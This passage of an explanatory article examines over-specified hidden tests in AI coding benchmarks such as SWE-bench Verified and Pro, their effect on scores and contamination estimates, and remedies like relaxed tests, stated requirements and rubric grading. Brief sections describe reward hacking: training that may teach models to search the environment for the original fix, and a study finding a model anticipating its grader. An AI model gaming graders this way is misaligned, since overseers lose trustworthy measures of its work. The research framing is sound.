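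For eight of the top ten Verified submissions, this rules out 326 of the 500 tasks. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code resolves 78.8% of all 500 tasks and 74.7% of the remaining 174. On tasks estimated to take one to four hours, its resolve rate falls from 45% (19 of 42) to 36% (9 of 25). Each of the top ten submissions loses at least a fifth of its score on these longer tasks. But the samples are small. At its original rate, TRAE would have solved about 11 of the 25 tasks instead of 9.

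The overall loss, relative to the original score, shrinks from 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for a 2025 model. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalize better and that the benchmark still reflects real progress. However, their method could miss what happened on django-14725. If a later rewrite removes a fix from the code, the task counts as clean, but the release notes can still give the name that the tests require. The study also covers all kinds of tasks, most of which have fair tests that an agent can pass without remembering anything.

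### What developers report

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reports scores of 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro, each averaged over five trials, and refers readers to the earlier Claude Mythos Preview system card for its memorization screening. In that screening, a Claude model estimates the probability that each patch came from memory. It gives weight to code and comments copied word for word, and discounts overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. If the screen flags a task for any model, Anthropic removes that task from every model's score. Anthropic concludes that memorization doesn't explain Mythos Preview's improvement.

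Such a screen is good at finding copied fixes but may miss a remembered detail. An agent that recalls only the name `edit_only` can write the rest of the patch itself, leaving little text in common with the reference fix. The benchmark paper *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared passing solutions with the reference patches and found far too little similarity to indicate copying. That check has the same limitation, because copying one word can be enough to pass an over-specified test.

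It can also be unclear which tasks a published score includes. *SWE Atlas* describes Anthropic as leaving the flagged problems out of the headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. But in the announcement's footnote, as quoted in the blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, Anthropic says only that the model still leads Opus 4.6 when those problems are excluded. The post objects that Anthropic published the full Pro score of 64.3% but did not identify the flagged problems or report a score that excludes them.

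### How many faulty Pro tasks must a model have passed?

The score on Pro can be checked against the number of tasks that OpenAI judged broken in its July audit. The best score OpenAI cites is 80.3%, the same as Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5. That is about 587 of the 731 public tasks, which leaves 144 failures. Even if every failure fell on a broken task, there wouldn't be enough failures to cover them all:

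broken tasks passed ≥ broken tasks − tasks failed

| | AI investigators' count | Engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault is weak tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Other broken tasks passed, at least | about 26 | about 36 |

The third row matters because passing a weak test requires no special explanation. Subtracting all the tasks with weak tests assumes that the model passed every one of them. The remaining 26 to 36 tasks have tests that are too strict, check something the description omits, or conflict with the description.

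The calculation assumes that the audit's labels are right and that the model faced the same tests. It also assigns each task one main fault, although the engineers often chose several. A task counted under weak tests could also contain an overly strict test, which would make the minimum too low.

The minimum is probably too low for another reason. It would be exact only if the model had solved every other task in the benchmark. If it had solved 95% of them, it would have passed 54 to 64 of the unfair tasks.

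None of this proves contamination. By OpenAI's two counts, about 170 to 180 tasks have faults other than weak tests, so 26 to 36 passes are only 15% to 20% of them. A model can pass a strict test by happening to make the required choice, and the top Verified submissions pass 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. Luck and common coding habits could therefore explain a pass rate of 20%.

They explain higher scores less convincingly. The company Morph's page on Pro lists a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, taken from a collection of developers' own figures. That score leaves only about 74 tasks unsolved, so the model must have passed at least 96 to 106 or so of the unfair ones, which is well over half.

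By the same calculation, Mythos 5's score of 95.5% on Verified leaves about 22 failures. OpenAI's engineers found narrow or wide tests in 75 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 52 of them. It must also have passed at least 94 (80%) of the 117 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. Some of those flags are wrong, and a more capable model may be much better at inferring what a project's maintainers would do. But few people would expect an engineer who had read only the issue and the code to match so many choices that the issue left open.

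### What a higher score then measures

Suppose two agents write correct patches for all of the roughly 170 unfair tasks in Pro, but the first supplies the details the tests require on 20% of these tasks and the second on 60%. The second agent passes 68 more tasks, which adds 9.3 points to its score, even though both agents fix the reported problems equally well. That difference is larger than the 8.6-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 (69.2%) and Mythos Preview (77.8%) in Anthropic's results.

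The second agent might have seen more of the benchmark, or it might be better at predicting what the maintainers would write. Predicting a maintainer's preferences from existing code is a useful skill. Remembering that Django uses the name `edit_only` helps someone who works with Django, but it won't help the agent name a parameter in a company's private code.

OpenAI concludes that gains on Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. The results from *BenchChecker* suggest that this claim is too strong for the benchmark as a whole, at least for models up to 2025. The claim is more plausible for the last few points of the score, because the tasks that most agents still fail include a large share of the over-specified ones.

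### What training on such tests rewards

AI developers also use tasks of this kind for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward comes from hidden tests, an over-specified test rewards patches for including the detail it requires, even though a patch can be correct without it.

One common training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose a model attempts django-16667 eight times. Seven patches extend the existing error handler and earn 0, while one returns `0-0-0` and earns 1. The average is 0.125, so the successful patch gets a signal of +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. Training then pushes the model away from the repair that most agents would naturally make. If all eight attempts fail, every signal is zero and the model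 learns nothing from the task.

Over many tasks, the model could raise its reward by learning to study the project's conventions more closely, which would be an improvement. It could also learn to add features nobody requested, rely on what it remembers of a project's later versions, or search the environment for the original fix. Repeated training on the same task could teach it the required string.

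Wang and colleagues warn that mismatched issues and pull requests make training data noisy and may teach models to write incomplete or unrelated patches instead of doing what the issue asks. They don't measure this effect on models, but they note that creators of training sets pair issues with pull requests the same way benchmark creators do. Researchers could measure the effect by training one copy of a model with the original tests and another with relaxed tests, then comparing how closely each follows new issues.

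Anthropic researchers studied a related effect, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions to look for signs that a version of Mythos 5 was considering how its work would be graded. In some coding environments, these signs became more common during training, usually without appearing in the model's written reasoning. When the researchers suppressed them, the model showed fewer of the presentation habits that graders had rewarded, such as describing minor decisions as judgment calls.

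Those environments used other AI models to grade behavior, so the result may not carry over to hidden tests. The effects were also mostly superficial, and Anthropic cautions that the tool can produce false descriptions. But the study supports the general concern that a model in training can learn both to do the task and to anticipate its grader.

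## What changes when the task states what the tests expect?

A hidden test that requires a function called `get_annotation` becomes fair once the task description mentions that name. One remedy for over-specified tests is therefore to keep the tests unchanged and add their requirements to the task description. The set of patches that pass (A) stays the same, but the set of correct patches (C) shrinks, because a working patch that uses another name now violates an instruction.

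Adding the tests' requirements to the task description can't let any new wrong patches through, because the tests stay the same. Stating a required name or value usually makes the task easier, because the agent has one less decision to make. But the task can become harder if the description has to include everything a wide test checks. In sympy-18199, for example, the description would have to ask for support for composite numbers, which is a much bigger job than returning the missing zero.

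### Requirements and interfaces in SWE-Bench Pro

Deng and colleagues built this remedy into SWE-Bench Pro. Each task description has up to three parts:

- The *problem statement* reads like a GitHub issue. Human writers compile it from commit messages, issues and pull requests, and fill in missing information. For one task, the original commit had only a one-line title about importing contacts in the vCard 4.0 format. The writer turned it into a full report with steps to reproduce the problem and the expected behavior.
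- The *requirements* list behavior that the tests check. If a test looks for a particular error message in a log, a requirement gives the exact wording.
- The *interface* gives the names, inputs, outputs and file locations of classes and functions that the reference fix adds or changes. Writers include it only when a task needs new or changed public interfaces.

One task comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's online book catalog. The problem statement calls for Google Books as a backup source when Amazon has no data on a book. An engineer could add this in many ways, but the requirements rule out most of them. The new source must be called `google_books`, and the file `scripts/affiliate_server.py` must contain a function called `stage_from_google_books`. The server may query Google Books only for 13-digit ISBNs, and only if the request sets two particular options to true.

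The interface also lists three separate functions to fetch the data, convert it and store it for import, as well as a new base class for background workers. The base class does not appear in the problem statement.

Deng and colleagues say that the requirements specify behavior, not implementation. This example contains no code, but it tells the agent which files to edit and how to divide the work into functions. An engineer given only the problem statement would have to make those decisions and could reasonably make different ones.

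### Removing the added text

Deng and colleagues also ran two models without the requirements and interface:

| Model | Full description | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

GPT-5's drop corresponds to about 128 of the 731 public tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute the drops to tests rejecting correct solutions. Without the added text, agents write more varied solutions, and the tests accept only a narrow range of them. This must explain part of the result, since a test that calls `stage_from_google_books` will reject almost any patch from an agent that was not given the name.

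But the same numbers would also fit if the added text helped the agents solve the problems. Leaving weak tests aside, a score is the share of tasks the agent solves correctly times the share of its correct patches that pass. Two extreme cases both match GPT-5's results:

- GPT-5 solves equally many tasks with or without the text. If the tests reject none of its correct patches when it has the text, they must reject 68% when it doesn't (1 − 8.4 ÷ 25.9).
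- The tests reject the same share of correct patches either way. GPT-5 must then solve only about a third as many tasks without the text.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Judging by Aggarwal and Hu's relaxed tests, the flagged tests on SWE-bench Verified reject at most about 11% of the leading agents' correct patches. The rate could be much higher for Pro's problem statements, because many of those tasks add new functions that the tests call by name, though 68% would be a very large share.

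The text probably also saves the agent time finding the right files and settling the design. Deng and colleagues limited each run to 50 turns and $2, and even with the full description, 394 of GPT-5's 541 failed runs ended before it submitted a patch. Without the text, an agent has fewer turns left to write code, so some of the extra failures may be runs that never submitted a patch for the tests to reject.

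In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences of 381 problem statements from Verified and Pro into categories, then removed one category at a time to test its effect. For bug reports, removing the desired behavior lowered the resolve rates of four models by an average of 8.0 points. Removing the reproduction steps, the details of the user's system and other leftover information lowered them by only 1.8 points in total.

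If a report gives a value or message that a test checks, it normally does so when describing the desired behavior, so wrong rejections may explain part of the 8 points. But that description also helps an agent write a correct fix. Removing the user's reason for wanting a feature from feature requests lowered scores by an average of 3.4 points, although the drop was statistically clear for only one of the four models. A reason rarely contains a name or value that a test requires, so if the effect is real, it suggests that extra information makes tasks easier as well as making the tests fairer.

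Someone could separate the two effects by reviewing the failed patches that agents wrote from the problem statement alone and counting how many were correct. They could also add only the missing names and values, without design guidance. Deng and colleagues report neither experiment. Aggarwal and Hu suggest adding the missing requirements to flagged tasks and measuring how much agents improve, but leave this for future work.

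### Missing and misleading requirements

Adding requirements makes a task fair only if the writers notice everything the tests require. They often miss something, and audits still find fault with about a third of Pro's public tasks. A writer who has read the reference fix may not realize that one of its choices needs explaining.

Prompts can omit requirements even when a benchmark's authors write the tasks from scratch. Yao and colleagues examined the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, whose authors wrote and reviewed the prompts themselves. In 29 tasks (26%), the reference solution met a requirement that the prompt didn't state and that most models with passing solutions had skipped. Yao and colleagues studied two of these tasks in detail and found that each prompt had two sensible readings, with the reference solution following one. DeepSWE's tests passed every solution they audited on those two tasks,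 but a stricter test would have rejected correct solutions.

Software can add some of the missing details. *SWE-rebench V2* describes a system that lists the functions and classes the tests use, with their signatures and a short description of each. Such a list would solve the problem in pylint-4551, where the tests import `get_annotation`, but not in django-16667, where the test requires the value `0-0-0`.

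Added details can also be wrong. In one Pro task that OpenAI describes, the agent has to turn entries from a table of contents into lines of text. The description specifies the format down to individual spaces and includes examples, but the hidden test requires something else. Here, each `␣` stands for one space at the start of the line:

```text
Description:  ␣| Chapter 1 | 1
Hidden test:  ␣␣| Chapter 1 | 1
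```

An agent that follows the example produces one space, and the test fails because it compares the text character by character. The same mismatch affects an entry that begins with two asterisks and an entry without a page number.

The second space may come from an empty field. If the code writes a space, an optional label and another space before the first bar, an entry without a label will have two spaces in a row. Web pages usually display repeated spaces as one, so the writer could easily have lost the second space when copying the example.

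In this case, the added detail made the task less fair, because an agent that follows the example will fail. Comparing the examples in the description with the strings in the test would have exposed the mistake. So would asking an engineer to write a fix from the description alone, as SWE-Bench Pro V2 later did.

### When is exact output a fair requirement?

The test would have been fair if the description had shown two spaces. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues describe a similar case in their paper on Auto Benchmark Audit. A test compares a program's output with a stored text that ends with a newline, an invisible character that marks the end of a line. A program that prints the same content without the final newline fails, although it works correctly. Adding a sentence such as "End the output with a newline" to the task would make the test fair without changing the test.

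If the task stated what the tests expect, a failure would mean that the agent had overlooked an instruction. That is a real fault, especially if another program has to read the output. But the test would still show little about whether the agent understood the underlying problem.

Following instructions exactly matters more when a task has a long list of exact requirements, because one mistake fails the whole task. Suppose an agent understands every problem but gets each stated detail right only 98% of the time. If each task has 20 such details and the mistakes are independent, the agent passes about 67% of tasks (0.98²⁰). It fails the other 33% only because it didn't follow the instructions exactly. The list also settles many questions that an engineer would otherwise have to investigate, so the score depends less on diagnosis and design.

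Exact grading also requires a complete description. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues audited 168 benchmarks in different fields and found that 65% of the major faults in mathematics benchmarks were in the instructions. These benchmarks usually compare a model's answer with a fixed one, so there is less room for error in grading. Mathematics also had the lowest share of tasks with a major fault, 13.2% compared with 25.7% overall. Exact checks can therefore work well when a few lines state the whole problem, but a change to a large code base is much harder to describe completely.

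### Using a program as the specification

A benchmark can also provide exact requirements without writing them down. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a working program and its documentation, but not its source code. The agent must write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg.

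The agent can run the original program with any input, but it can't read the program file or use the internet. It may write the new program in any language and organize the code however it likes. Hidden tests run the new program and check what a user could observe, such as the printed text, the files it creates and the exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded.

These tests can't require a particular helper function, because they don't inspect the code. They can require an arbitrary error message, but the agent can find the wording by causing the same error in the original program. Yang and colleagues compare this to a developer asking a product manager what should happen in a given situation. Four models they studied closely spent 23% to 34% of their actions examining the original program.

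The original program determines the correct output, so the tests can be very strict. An AI agent with access to the source code wrote most of them, and an automatic checker flagged weak ones for revision, including those that checked only the exit code, searched for text shorter than 15 characters, or accepted either of two results. A dummy program passed an average of 3.7% of the tests with the checker, compared with 18.5% without it.

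The rule against accepting either of two results would be a mistake in a benchmark based on GitHub issues. The issue in django-16667 allows several return values, so a fair test must accept more than one. In ProgramBench, the agent can run the original program and see which value it returns.

Yang and colleagues call a test over-specified only if it checks a detail that the task doesn't state and the agent can't discover. They considered separating meaningful behavior from accidents of implementation, but found the distinction too subjective. For example, the eighth decimal place may be irrelevant in one program but essential in another that calculates a satellite's path. They therefore allow tests of any behavior that is observable and consistent from run to run, so an agent may have to reproduce the original program's bugs. MirrorCode, a similar benchmark, instead uses programs that its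 creators selected by hand because they thought a human engineer could feasibly rebuild them.

An agent may have no realistic chance of finding a behavior that it could discover in principle. A LessWrong post, *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, compares this to a program that behaves differently only when someone types a secret phrase. The post also reports a real case in seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, where the tests use two commands, including `kfreq`, that the documentation given to the agent doesn't mention. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, report finding no tests of undocumented commands in their audit of all 200 tasks.

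If the post is right, an agent would have to guess a command's name before it could learn what the command does. Tasks have a median of 770 tests, and an agent resolves a task only by passing all of them, so a single hidden command can make it fail. The post recommends testing only behavior that an agent could reasonably find, and giving more weight to important tests. In Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a later set of 50 tasks based on the same idea, human reviewers decide ambiguous cases while the tasks are being built.

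### Should tasks be as vague as real requests?

Detailed requirements make benchmark tasks unlike most requests that coding agents receive. Kim and colleagues analyzed 718 opening requests from real sessions between developers and agents. In 88%, the user described the problem or the desired feature and added little or nothing else. The same was true of only 7% of the problem statements in Verified and Pro. Engineers routinely have to work out what someone wants from a short message and the existing code, and a benchmark that spells everything out can't measure how well agents do this.

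Vaguer requests can also change how models rank. When Kim and colleagues rewrote the 381 tasks in the style of real requests, the resolve rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 points, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second.

However, Kim and colleagues shortened the requests without changing the tests. If a deleted sentence contained a value that a test requires, an agent could write a correct fix for the shorter request and still fail. Part of the 6.4-point drop may therefore come from tests that became over-specified when the requests were shortened, rather than from agents misunderstanding the user. A test can fairly require only what the agent could have learned from the request, the repository or another available source.

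A benchmark can give the agent a vague request and still grade it fairly. Its tests can accept every reasonable interpretation, or it can let the agent ask questions, as an engineer would. *SLR-Eval* (2026) describes two benchmarks, Ambig-SWE and ClarifyCodeBench, that leave details out of the task and let the agent question a simulated user before it writes any code. A strict test of a missing detail is then fair if the user would have supplied that detail when asked.

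The designs measure different abilities:

| What the agent receives | Ability the score mainly reflects |
|---|---|
| The original issue | Diagnosing the problem and designing a fix, but also matching the original author's choices if the tests are over-specified |
| An issue with detailed requirements and interfaces | Carrying out a specification accurately in an unfamiliar code base |
| A working program and its documentation | Discovering behavior through experiments and designing software that reproduces it |
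| A short request and a user who answers questions | Noticing what is missing, asking about it and using the answers |

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their main results measure how well models implement a change when given "significant details" rather than how well they resolve ambiguity. A higher score with the added requirements therefore doesn't show that an agent would do better on the original issue.

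A single score can also hide where an agent went wrong. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) presents SWE-RPG, which scores an agent's understanding of the requirements, its plan and its code separately. Separate scores can distinguish an agent that misunderstands a vague request but writes sound code for its own interpretation from one that understands the request but writes faulty code. Both would fail an ordinary benchmark task.

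## How can tests be written to accept every correct fix?

The other remedy for over-specified tests is to rewrite the tests and leave the task description unchanged. The set of correct patches (C) then stays the same, and the set of patches that pass (A) must grow to include all of C, preferably without admitting wrong patches. This requires the test writer to derive each check from the issue instead of copying it from the reference fix's output.

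### Replacing a strict check with a fair one

Aggarwal and Hu had a model relax the tests they had flagged, and listed the typical repairs in its instructions. The same techniques work for writing new tests.

A test should use the public behavior that the issue describes. In django-11790, the username field of a login form should include `maxlength` in its HTML again. The original test looks at a number in memory, while the relaxed one looks at the HTML:

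```python
# Before
assert form.fields["username"].widget.attrs["maxlength"] == 255

# After
assert 'maxlength="255"' in str(form["username"])
```

The relaxed test accepts patches that store the limit as either a number or text. Of the 23 failed patches that Aggarwal and Hu reran on this task, 22 passed the relaxed test. The same approach would work for pylint-4551, where a test could run pyreverse on a small file and look for the type in the finished diagram, without importing `get_annotation`.

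For an error, the test should check the exception type and only the part of the message that the issue calls for. In astropy-13033, the user wanted the error to say which required column is missing. Here is a simplified version, in which `remove_required` stands for the steps that cause the error:

```python
# Before: the whole sentence must match
with pytest.raises(ValueError) as error:
    remove_required(table, "a")
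assert str(error.value) == "TimeSeries object is invalid - expected ..."

# After: the message must name the missing column
with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="flux"):
    remove_required(table, "flux")
```

The new test also renames the column. With `match="a"`, the old misleading message would pass because "invalid" contains the letter a. Even the improved test doesn't check whether the message makes sense. It would accept `unexpected column: flux`, which names the right column but wrongly calls it unexpected.

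If several return values are acceptable, the author could list them all. But for django-16667, a list with `0-0-0` and the 19-digit year would still leave out `0-12-1`, which is just as reasonable. It is safer to check what happens to the value next:

```python
# Before
assert widget.value_from_datadict(data, {}, "date") == "0-0-0"

# After: the form reports an invalid date and doesn't crash
form = DateForm(data)
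assert not form.is_valid()
assert "date" in form.errors
```

The old code still fails this test because it raises an `OverflowError` while the form reads the data. A fix can return any string that Django rejects as a date and still pass.

When the issue leaves the order open, the test can sort both sides before comparing them:

```python
# Before
assert unique([3, 1, 3]) == [3, 1]

# After
assert sorted(unique([3, 1, 3, 3])) == [1, 3]
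```

Converting the result to a Python set discards duplicates as well as order, so the test `set(unique([3, 1, 3])) == {1, 3}` would pass even if `unique` returned the list unchanged.

Some problems have too many correct answers to list, but there may be a property that all of them share. Suppose an issue reports that SymPy crashes when it integrates sin(x)cos(x). The answer could be sin²(x)/2, −cos²(x)/2 or −cos(2x)/4, which differ only by constants. Differentiating any of them gives back the original function:

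```python
# Before
assert integrate(sin(x)*cos(x), x) == sin(x)**2/2

# After
result = integrate(sin(x)*cos(x), x)
assert simplify(diff(result, x) - sin(x)*cos(x)) == 0
assert not result.has(Integral)
```

The last line is there because SymPy can also return an unevaluated `Integral` object. Differentiating that object gives back the original function, so a patch that avoids the crash by returning it would still satisfy the property.

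Sometimes the best way to fix a test is to delete a check. The test for django-12308 includes a dictionary that the database could not store as JSON. Aggarwal and Hu's relaxed version omits that case, and all 20 patches they reran passed.

### Rewriting the scikit-learn test

In scikit-learn-14520, a user pointed out that `transform` ignores its `copy` argument and asked why. This is a shortened version of the test that OpenAI reprinted in 2024:

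```python
msg = "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22"
with pytest.warns(DeprecationWarning, match=msg):
    vectorizer.transform(docs, copy=True)
```

The first step is to drop the exact wording. Python also has a second category, `FutureWarning`, for deprecation notices aimed at end users, and the test can accept either:

```python
with pytest.warns((DeprecationWarning, FutureWarning), match="copy"):
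    vectorizer.transform(docs, copy=True)
```

The unfixed code issues no warning, so it still fails. A patch with the message `The copy argument has no effect and will disappear in 0.24` now passes.

However, the user never asked for a warning. A patch that makes `transform` respect the argument would still fail, as would one that only documents the behavior. Copying the newly built table doesn't change the result, so a test that checks only results can't distinguish the first patch from the unfixed code. The test could mock an internal component and check that `copy=True` reaches it, but then it would depend on how the author organized the code.

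Rewriting the test therefore can't make this task fair. The benchmark's creators have to either state in the description that the maintainers want to deprecate the argument or drop the task. Aggarwal and Hu instruct the model to leave a task alone if no edit would let the tests accept other correct fixes while still rejecting the unfixed code.

### Trying the tests on right and wrong patches

A test's author can check a new test by running it on four kinds of patch. It should reject the unfixed code and accept the reference fix. It should also accept correct fixes written in other ways, and reject plausible wrong ones. For the `unique` example, where the unfixed function returns the list unchanged, only the last test gets all four right:

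| Test | Unfixed code | Reference fix (keeps original order) | Correct alternative (sorts) | Wrong patch (deletes one repeat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `unique([3, 1, 3]) == [3, 1]` | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| `set(unique([3, 1, 3])) == {1, 3}` | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| `sorted(unique([3, 1, 3, 3])) == [1, 3]` | fails | passes | passes | fails |

SWE-bench ran its tests only on the unfixed code and the reference fix. The first test in the table gives the right result for both of these but the wrong result for the other two patches.

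Even the check on the reference fix can reveal problems. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran the reference solutions of all 113 DeepSWE tasks through the benchmark's own tests. Four failed, even when run alone. Kim didn't determine whether the tasks were broken, the tests gave inconsistent results, or the software environment had changed. The check took less than an hour and cost under a dollar. In June 2026, Datacurve published *DeepSWE v1.1*, which updated the environments and removed unreliable tests from some tasks. The models' scores and ranking changed little.

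Correct alternative fixes are harder to find. Patches that passed the original tests can't reveal a requirement that is still too strict, because they all met it. Someone has to write a new solution or find a correct one among the failed patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, in which each task's author must write a valid solution that differs from the reference. If that solution fails, the grading is too rigid.

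The same author also tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. Devin looks for further ways to cheat. The author then writes four solutions of varying quality to check that their scores spread between 0 and 100%.

*Mutation testing* can produce wrong patches in bulk. A tool makes small changes to working code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and counts how many the tests catch. *CodeAssay* (2026) reports that the hidden tests in its benchmark of 185 code-generation tasks caught 2,999 of 4,008 such changes, or 75%. Some of the changes they missed may be harmless, since changing code doesn't always change what the program does.

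A high mutation score doesn't mean that a test is fair, though. If the mutation tool changes the wording of an error message, a test that requires the exact text catches the change and scores higher than a fair test, which accepts the new wording. An author who tried only to raise the score would therefore write over-specified tests, so authors also need to check that their tests accept other correct fixes.

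### When a relaxed test accepts too much

The relaxed test for pylint-4661, the task about moving Pylint's data to a folder that follows the XDG specification, shows what can happen when nobody tries a wrong patch. Written out as code, the original test and Aggarwal and Hu's relaxed version amount to this:

```python
home, path = Path.home(), Path(PYLINT_HOME)

# Before
assert PYLINT_HOME == appdirs.user_cache_dir("pylint")

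# After
assert path.is_absolute() and "pylint" in str(path)
assert path != home / ".pylint.d" and path.parent != home
```

All 30 rerun patches passed the relaxed test. But the test also accepts `/tmp/pylint`, and Linux systems commonly clear `/tmp` on restart, so Pylint could lose its saved results.

The relaxed test mostly describes where the folder must not be, and almost every other path meets that description. A better test would say where the folder may be:

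```python
allowed = [home / ".local/share", home / ".cache", home / ".local/state"]
assert any(folder in path.parents for folder in allowed)
```

This version rejects `/tmp/pylint`. The third folder is easy to forget, but the XDG specification sets it aside for data such as logs and history, which fairly describes Pylint's saved results. A test that allowed only the first two folders would still be over-specified. Relaxing a test well therefore takes almost as much knowledge of the subject as fixing the bug.

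### What benchmark builders do

*AInsteinBench* (2025) had scientists revise its tests. Its 244 tasks come from six scientific software projects, in fields such as quantum chemistry and fluid dynamics. Specialists examined each test, added cases where it was too weak, and removed checks that forced a particular implementation.

Tests of scientific code need some leeway because two correct programs can round differently and disagree in the last few digits. The specialists therefore compare results within a numerical tolerance. They also found problems with limits on iterations, the repeated steps in which a program improves an approximate answer. A test that allows too few steps rejects a valid fix that reaches the right answer slightly later. But tolerances can also be too loose, and *AInsteinBench* lists this among the causes of wrong acceptances. Its creators concede that they couldn't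 eliminate wrong rejections or wrong acceptances. They also used the first remedy, adding the names and signatures of new functions to the task description if the tests call them.

Datacurve used no inherited tests in DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, it wrote 113 new tasks for 91 active projects and never submitted the solutions to those projects. It also wrote each task's tests by hand. According to the dataset's description on Harbor, a site that hosts benchmarks, the tests accept any solution with the right observable behavior, whatever names it uses internally. The reference solution is included for reviewers to read.

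Datacurve's own figures show few wrong rejections, so this seems to have worked. However, Yao and colleagues rejected many of the passing patches in a stricter audit, so some of the tests may accept incomplete patches as well as correct ones.

FrontierCode relies the most on project maintainers. More than 20 of them wrote the 150 tasks in its first version, and each task took over 40 hours. A patch must meet every "blocker", a condition the maintainer would require before merging it. Other criteria, such as readability, only affect how high the patch scores.

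For open-ended tasks, FrontierCode also adapts the tests to each patch. A language model edits the test code, or sometimes the patched program, so that the two use the same function names or error wording. This could allow a patch to pass when it implements the job of `get_annotation` under another name. But different patches are then checked with slightly different tests, and the model's edits might hide a real mistake.

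Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but in one place that figure covers only wrong acceptances, and in another it covers both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version of the benchmark, with 43% more blocking criteria. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, compared with 60% in the first version. Some of the original changes had subtle faults, and one contained a security vulnerability. A test copied from such a change could have required agents to reproduce the fault.

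The new version also puts more weight on "thoroughness", meaning requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program and a closely related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. This is reasonable, but distinguishing a careful inference from a guess is as hard here as distinguishing a score of 2 from a 3 on Aggarwal and Hu's scale.

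Some of FrontierCode's criteria would count as over-specified if the only question were whether the code works. In one task, the agent has to add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 called it for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users see the same text, but the patch fails a blocker. Lu and colleagues object that if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, the warning would be split between two places. A maintainer could well ask in a review for the whole warning to go through `LOG_WARNING()`, but the patch does what the program's users need today. A failure on FrontierCode therefore doesn't always mean that the code is wrong. Because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, outsiders can't check how often its criteria are over-specified.

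### Grading with a checklist instead of tests

A benchmark can also have a language model grade each patch against a *rubric*, a checklist of what a good patch should do, instead of running tests. Gerek and colleagues tried this on SWE-bench Verified, and the scores for django-16667 and django-14122 come from their rubrics.

The AI agent that writes each rubric knows nothing about the reference fix except how many lines it changed, which determines how long the rubric should be. The agent is supposed to include only criteria that any correct patch could meet, and gives each a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). A second model then decides which criteria a patch meets:

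rubric score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

If the criteria have weights of 3, 3, 2 and 1 and a patch misses only the one with weight 2, it scores 7 ÷ 9, or about 0.78. The same patch might score 0 on a test-based benchmark.

Gerek and colleagues compared the rubric scores with test results for 7,291 patches from 15 agents. They used the 400 tasks that had both passing and failing patches. In a random pair of one passing and one failing patch for the same task, the passing patch has the higher rubric score about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. Perfect agreement wouldn't be desirable, since a rubric that always agreed with the tests would also reject the correct fixes they reject.

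Ranking the agents by the rubric scores of only their failed patches gave almost the same order as ranking them by resolve rate, with a Spearman correlation of 0.968. So when agents that resolve more tasks do fail, their patches tend to meet more of the requirements.

A rubric costs about 25 cents to write, and grading a patch with it costs about half a cent. Rubrics also work for projects that are difficult to install or have no suitable tests.

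The main weakness of having a model grade patches is that nobody runs the code. Gerek and colleagues found that the grading model had missed defects that stopped the program from running. The simplest defect of this kind is a syntax error, such as a missing bracket, which can make a whole file unusable. A test would fail immediately, but a reader checking whether the patch handles very large years might not notice the error.

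Rubrics can also favor patches that resemble the reference fix. Among patches that passed the tests, these scored higher, especially on criteria about which files to change. The agent that wrote the rubrics had no access to the fix, so it may have arrived at the same design by reasoning, or it may have memorized the fix during training, a risk that Gerek and colleagues acknowledge. Either way, a correct patch that solves the problem elsewhere in the code loses points.

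The rubrics aren't fully independent of the tests either. Gerek and colleagues improved the instructions for writing the rubrics with an automatic tool that used test results as feedback. Agreement was just as good (84%) on tasks left out of this tuning, so the tuning didn't simply fit the rubrics to particular tasks. But it may still have favored rubrics that share the tests' general tendencies.

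A rubric may be most useful alongside tests. When a patch fails the tests but scores highly on the rubric, as nine patches did on django-16667, a person can review that task first.

### Publishing the audit with the score

Faults will remain even in carefully written tests, so readers need to know about them. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail, which would explain:

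- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed
- which names and other interface details the tests require without stating them
- what the creators did to keep the answers out of training data
- how much uncertainty remains

If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should also show a score for that part alone. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues make a similar recommendation in their paper on Auto Benchmark Audit, because dropping the tasks they flagged changed scores on all five benchmarks they checked. On DABstep, a data analysis benchmark, the average score rose by about 13 points when they dropped every task with a suspected fault.

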